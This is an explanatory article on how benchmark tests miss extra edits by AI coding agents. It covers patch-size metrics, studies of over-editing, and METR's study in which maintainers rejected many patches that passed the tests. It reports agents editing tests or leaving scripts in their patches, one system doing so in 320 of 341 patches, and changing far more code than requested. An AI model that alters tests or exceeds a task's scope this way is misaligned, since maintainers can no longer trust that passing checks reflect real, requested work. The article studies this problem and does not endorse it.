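| Extra change | Example | Can pass-to-pass tests notice it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover file | a script that reproduces the bug | almost never, because no existing test uses the file |
| Refactoring | a renamed variable or a reorganized function | only if the agent makes a mistake |
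| Handling of an unrequested case | a guard against inputs of the wrong type | only if an existing test tries such an input |
| Edit that breaks other code | a changed default that another module relies on | yes, if one of the listed tests covers what broke |

Leftover files used to be common. Among the older agents that Ceka and colleagues studied, OpenHands with GPT-4o left about one reproduction script per patch. Such files are rare in Goel and colleagues' data, which cover 6,728 resolved patches by 18 recent models on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 3,987 blocks of code that the tests did not need, only 154 came from exploring or debugging. All 18 models ran in GitHub's Copilot CLI, so other agents may still leave more behind.

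If the tests still pass after a refactoring, that shows the agent did it competently, but not that anyone wanted it.

Tests seldom cover code that handles unrequested cases, because few programmers write tests for inputs a function was never meant to accept. Goel and colleagues had a language model write short scripts that called the changed code with and without each unneeded block. Of the 3,559 blocks they could check, 89% changed what the program did, for instance by raising or suppressing an error, even though the benchmark's tests passed with or without them. The PatchDiff study found that agents added behaviour (27.3% of the differences it examined) more often than they left it out (5.2%).

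Pass-to-pass tests are best at catching edits that break other code, but SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request touched. Rubrics have not made up for this so far. Gerek and colleagues' criteria on collateral damage barely separated resolved from unresolved patches, with an AUROC of 0.583.

### File overlap and line deviation

Since tests miss most extra changes, some researchers compare the size of a patch with the size of the reference patch. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Commit*, use two such measures. If F(p) and F(r) are the sets of files that the candidate and reference patches edit, and L(p) and L(r) are the numbers of lines they change:

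```
file overlap   = |F(p) ∩ F(r)| / |F(p) ∪ F(r)|
line deviation = (L(p) − L(r)) / L(r)
```

File overlap is the number of files that both patches edit, divided by the number that either patch edits. Suppose the reference patch changes 7 lines in one file, and an agent changes 42 lines in three files, including that one. The patches share one file out of three, so the file overlap is 1/3. The line deviation is (42 − 7)/7 = 5, because the agent changed 35 more lines than the reference patch, which is five times the reference patch's 7 lines.

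A patch with these scores could be good or bad. The agent might have made the same 7-line fix, then added a 30-line regression test and a 5-line entry in the project's release notes. Or it might have rewritten parts of two unrelated modules. In astropy-14096, the extra lines were in the fix itself. According to Ceka and colleagues, the developer restored Python's default attribute lookup in 7 lines, while an agent wrote 53 lines of fallback logic and explicit checks, a line deviation of 6.6.

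Line deviation is also awkward to average. It cannot fall below −1, but it has no upper limit, so a few enormous patches can determine the average.

Li and colleagues used both measures to test whether an agent's patches fit a project better after it has studied the project's earlier commits. When Claude Opus 4.6 had not studied them, its average file overlap was 61% to 72% across four comparisons, and its average line deviation was 0.88 to 1.59. Studying earlier commits improved each measure in three of the four comparisons. But there were only seven test tasks, all from one internal repository. On one task, the agent edited the wrong file and scored 0% without studying earlier commits, but scored 100% after studying them. That task alone raises a seven-task average by 14 points, and the largest improvement in any comparison was 19 points.

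### How much agents over-edit

Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, measured the resolved patches of 28 systems from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Every system changed more lines than the reference patches did. The median system changed an average of 122% more lines and edited 13% more files. The four most extreme systems changed at least 1,000% more lines, and they also most often edited tests or left reproduction scripts in their patches. One of them, from the company Zai, did one or the other in 320 of its 341 resolved patches.

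Goel and colleagues found a similar ratio with newer models, but they also separated the edits by type:

| Lines counted | Median model's lines, relative to the reference patch |
|---|---|
| All lines | 2.33 times |
| Lines outside test files | 1.09 times |
| Lines of code only | 0.86 times |

Most of the apparent excess arises because the reference patch leaves out the human's tests, so an agent that adds a regression test seems to have written too much.

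Many of the tests that agents added were useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code and counted how many each set of tests caught. The agents' tests caught 68%, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's tests. They also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

To find out how much of the code was necessary, Goel and colleagues removed each block of changes in turn and reran the benchmark's tests. If the tests still passed, they called the block unneeded. In the `parse_date` example, one block in four is needed. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in the developer's patch. This method probably undercounts unneeded refactoring. If an agent renames a function and updates a call to it elsewhere, removing either edit alone breaks the program, so both count as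 needed.

Models also vary widely around this average. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of Verified tasks, 80.6% and 81.4%, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded blocks of code per task and Gemini left 1.23. A leaderboard that reports only resolved tasks would not show this difference.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks that mostly ask for new features, most of the extra edits were code rather than tests. The models that solved more tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code, although agents as a group did about as well as the developers.

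Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, used a different design and reached a less favourable conclusion. They took 400 short, working Python functions and planted one or two small bugs in each. Each function therefore had a known repair of at most two lines, which was to undo the planted change. For one function, changing a single line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4's version also passed them, but it deleted five lines and added 60 that checked the inputs, converted data types and handled missing values.

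Zhu and colleagues had people inspect 100 passing repairs that were much larger than the known one. Excluding cases the inspectors could not decide, 82% contained unnecessary edits and the rest were valid alternative fixes. So even when researchers know the smallest repair, a much larger one does not always mean that the model over-edited.

The two studies do not contradict each other. Zhu and colleagues compared models' repairs with the smallest known repair, while Goel and colleagues compared agents with human developers, who also write more code than necessary.

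Zhu and colleagues appear to disagree with Luo and colleagues about whether it helps to ask for a small patch. Zhu and colleagues added a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible". Averaged over 50 model settings, this reduced the excess edits by about a third and raised the share of repairs that passed by 2.3 points. In the leaderboard data, systems whose prompts included a request for minimal changes wrote patches about as large as those from other systems. Zhu and colleagues' result is better evidence that asking helps, because they gave the same models the same tasks with and without the request, while the leaderboard systems differed in many other ways. However, they tested the request only on single functions.

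### Why the reference patch is a poor size limit

A size comparison works only if the reference patch contains only what the task needs. Suppose a developer fixed a bug in 10 lines and tidied up 40 lines of unrelated code in the same pull request. An agent that makes only the 10-line fix gets a line deviation of (10 − 50)/50 = −0.8, as if it had left most of the work undone. An agent that makes the fix and adds 40 needless lines gets 0, a perfect score. If the tidying was in three other files, the agent that made only the fix also gets a file overlap of only 1/4. Something similar would happen with sympy-18199, where the reference patch fixes three issues but the agent is told about only one.

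Reference patches often contain more changes than the task requires. To collect concise patches for training, Luo and colleagues had GPT-5.2 screen 11,821 reference patches from SWE-bench's training tasks. The model classified 4,109 (35%) as minimal and free of padding such as needless helper functions or cosmetic edits. No person checked how strict the model was, so the other 65% may include many patches that a maintainer would consider tidy.

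In Goel and colleagues' removal test, 33% of all the developers' code blocks on Verified were not needed to pass the benchmark's tests. The average of 14% per patch is lower because half of the developers' patches have just one code block, which always counts as needed. On SWE-bench Pro, less than half of the developers' code in an average patch was needed to pass the tests.

However, most of that code was working code that no test covered. When Goel and colleagues ran their scripts on the developers' unneeded blocks, 84% of the blocks changed the program's behaviour.

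This makes it hard to say whether agents over-edit more than people do. Goel and colleagues tried three definitions of a needed block:

| A block is needed if | Agents' code needed | Developers' code needed |
|---|---|---|
| the tests fail without it | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| the tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| the tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% |

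Agents do worse than developers only under the definition that uses the developer's patch as the standard. That definition favours developers, because any block of theirs that changes behaviour automatically matches their own patch. The definition that counts any change of behaviour as needed is too generous to agents, since it would include the needless type guard in `parse_date`.

Automatic clean-up has the same difficulty. Goel and colleagues deleted every block of code whose removal broke neither the agent's own tests nor the project's regression tests. This removed 67% of the unneeded code (as defined in the middle row), but more than half of the deleted blocks were needed, and 11% of the patches no longer passed the benchmark's tests. Asking the model to justify each edit broke only 1.8% of patches, but it found just over a third of the unneeded code.

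Luo and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite patches more concisely. It cut the average excess across four systems from 242% to 4%, and in nearly every setting the systems resolved at least as many tasks as before. But a task counted as resolved if the patch passed the benchmark's tests, so the rewriting may have removed useful behaviour that those tests do not cover.

In Cognition's FrontierCode, open-source maintainers instead define what "mergeable" means for their own project, with criteria for whether a patch works and how far it strays from the task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each patch gets a weighted rubric score, which drops to zero if the patch fails any criterion marked as a blocker. A maintainer can therefore treat a stray edit to an important file as disqualifying and a stray comment as a minor fault, a difference that line counts don't capture.

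### METR's maintainer study

In a March 2026 study, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) whether they would merge agents' patches. They reviewed 296 patches. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and agents' test scores on those issues were close to their scores on the full set.

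The patches came from existing runs of five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR removed debugging files by hand because nobody had told the agents to delete them, so the study cannot show how often maintainers would reject a patch for leftover files.

METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub as they would any pull request. They also reviewed 47 reference patches, a random half of the human solutions. METR told them that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. The maintainers could sometimes have guessed by recognizing a change their project had merged or noticing habits typical of AI-written code.

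Each maintainer either accepted a patch or requested changes, and estimated from 0% to 100% how far it had come towards being mergeable. When they requested changes, they gave the main reason:

- **Core functionality:** the patch does not resolve the issue, or it has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch touches unrelated code and causes a fault there.
- **Code quality:** the patch is verbose, ignores the project's standards, or has similar problems.

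For its main result, METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as one the maintainers would reject. On average, the models' merge rates were 34.9 percentage points below their test scores, or 24.2 points after adjusting for how strict the maintainers were. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

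The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the larger gap for pytest could reflect its reviewer's standards as much as the project's.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. The exact values are uncertain because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR considers the large difference robust.

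Maintainers rejected patches for different reasons depending on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found faults in core functionality in more of its passing patches. Claude 4 Opus hardly raised the merge rate, although many more of its rejected patches had only code-quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models.

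These categories do not separate extra changes from other faults. A maintainer who objected to a needless refactoring would probably have chosen "code quality", which also covers faults like badly named variables. The study shows that maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests, but not how many of those rejections were due to extra changes.

### How 34% becomes 50%

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 reference patches, although the projects had merged all of them. A perfect agent could hardly expect to do better under the same review, so METR expressed each model's merge rate as a percentage of that baseline:

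```
adjusted merge rate = share of the model's patches accepted / share of reference patches accepted
                    = 34% / 68%
                    = 50%
```

Test scores need no such correction, because every reference patch passes the tests.

METR's error margins do not include the uncertainty in the baseline. With 47 patches, the true baseline acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. Adjusting a raw rate of 34% for the baseline would then give anywhere from 63% down to 43%.

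The adjustment also treats the 68% as noise that affects all patches equally. Some of the rejected reference patches may have had real faults that the original reviewers missed or tolerated. In that case, an adjusted score of 100% would mean that an agent's patches are as acceptable as the ones these projects merged in the past, including the faulty ones.

### What the 68% says about a single commit

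Maintainers would have sent back about a third of the changes that benchmarks use as correct answers. The projects' standards may have risen since the changes were merged, or the new reviewers may have had different preferences from the original ones. The new reviewers also saw the patches without the automated checks that normally accompany a pull request.

The progress ratings suggest that most of these objections were about details. On average, the reference patches were rated about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and 85% of them were rated at 80% or higher. A merged commit is therefore good evidence of what fixes an issue, but much weaker evidence about style, structure and scope, where even maintainers of the same project disagree. Similarity scores and line counts rely on the reference patch as a standard for these qualities.

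METR checked whether such disagreements explained its main result by repeating the analysis with an easier standard, counting a patch as successful if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8, so disputes over the last details account for some of it. But the models still scored only about half as high as the tests indicated.

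Decisions on live pull requests are even harder to interpret than METR's maintainer reviews, which required a decision and a reason for every patch. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examines the discussions of 353 rejected pull requests that agents had submitted to popular open-source projects. Of these, 35.7% showed clear signs that the agent's change had failed; 31.2% were closed for process reasons, such as a duplicate submission or a lack of activity; and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

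### Correct patches among the failures

METR's main result assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. METR checked 31 failing patches and found a valid one on only 1 of 27 issues, which supports this assumption. Correcting the merge rates for that issue hardly changed the results.

This is weak evidence that overspecified tests are rare. METR took the 31 patches from a pilot and a later check, not from a random sample. With 27 issues, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. Reviewers who reject a third of merged patches will probably also reject some patches that fix the issue and fail only an unfair test.

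### One attempt, no automated checks and older models

Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor normally revises a pull request after review. The reference patches had been through that process, so METR warns against reading the comparison as a contest between people and agents on equal terms, and it does not claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable patches. In practice, some agents' pull requests do get help from reviewers. Of the 364 merged ones that Peralta and colleagues read, 15.4% had needed a reviewer's feedback or commits, often to add missing tests or to follow the project's conventions. METR expects that better prompts would also fix many of the code-quality problems.

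The maintainers could not run tests or style checks, because the projects' automated systems do not work on such old versions of the code. METR told them the patches had passed the benchmark's tests and asked them not to object to missing tests. This request favoured the agents, since a real reviewer might reject a patch without tests.

The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is more than a year old. Its successors score much higher on the same benchmark, but the study cannot show whether their merge rates have risen as fast.

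METR's evidence on that question is uncertain. Across the five models, the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but this difference has a standard error of 5.5 and is not statistically significant at the 5% level. When METR left out GPT-5, which did not have the top score when it was released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, merge rates rose faster than test scores.
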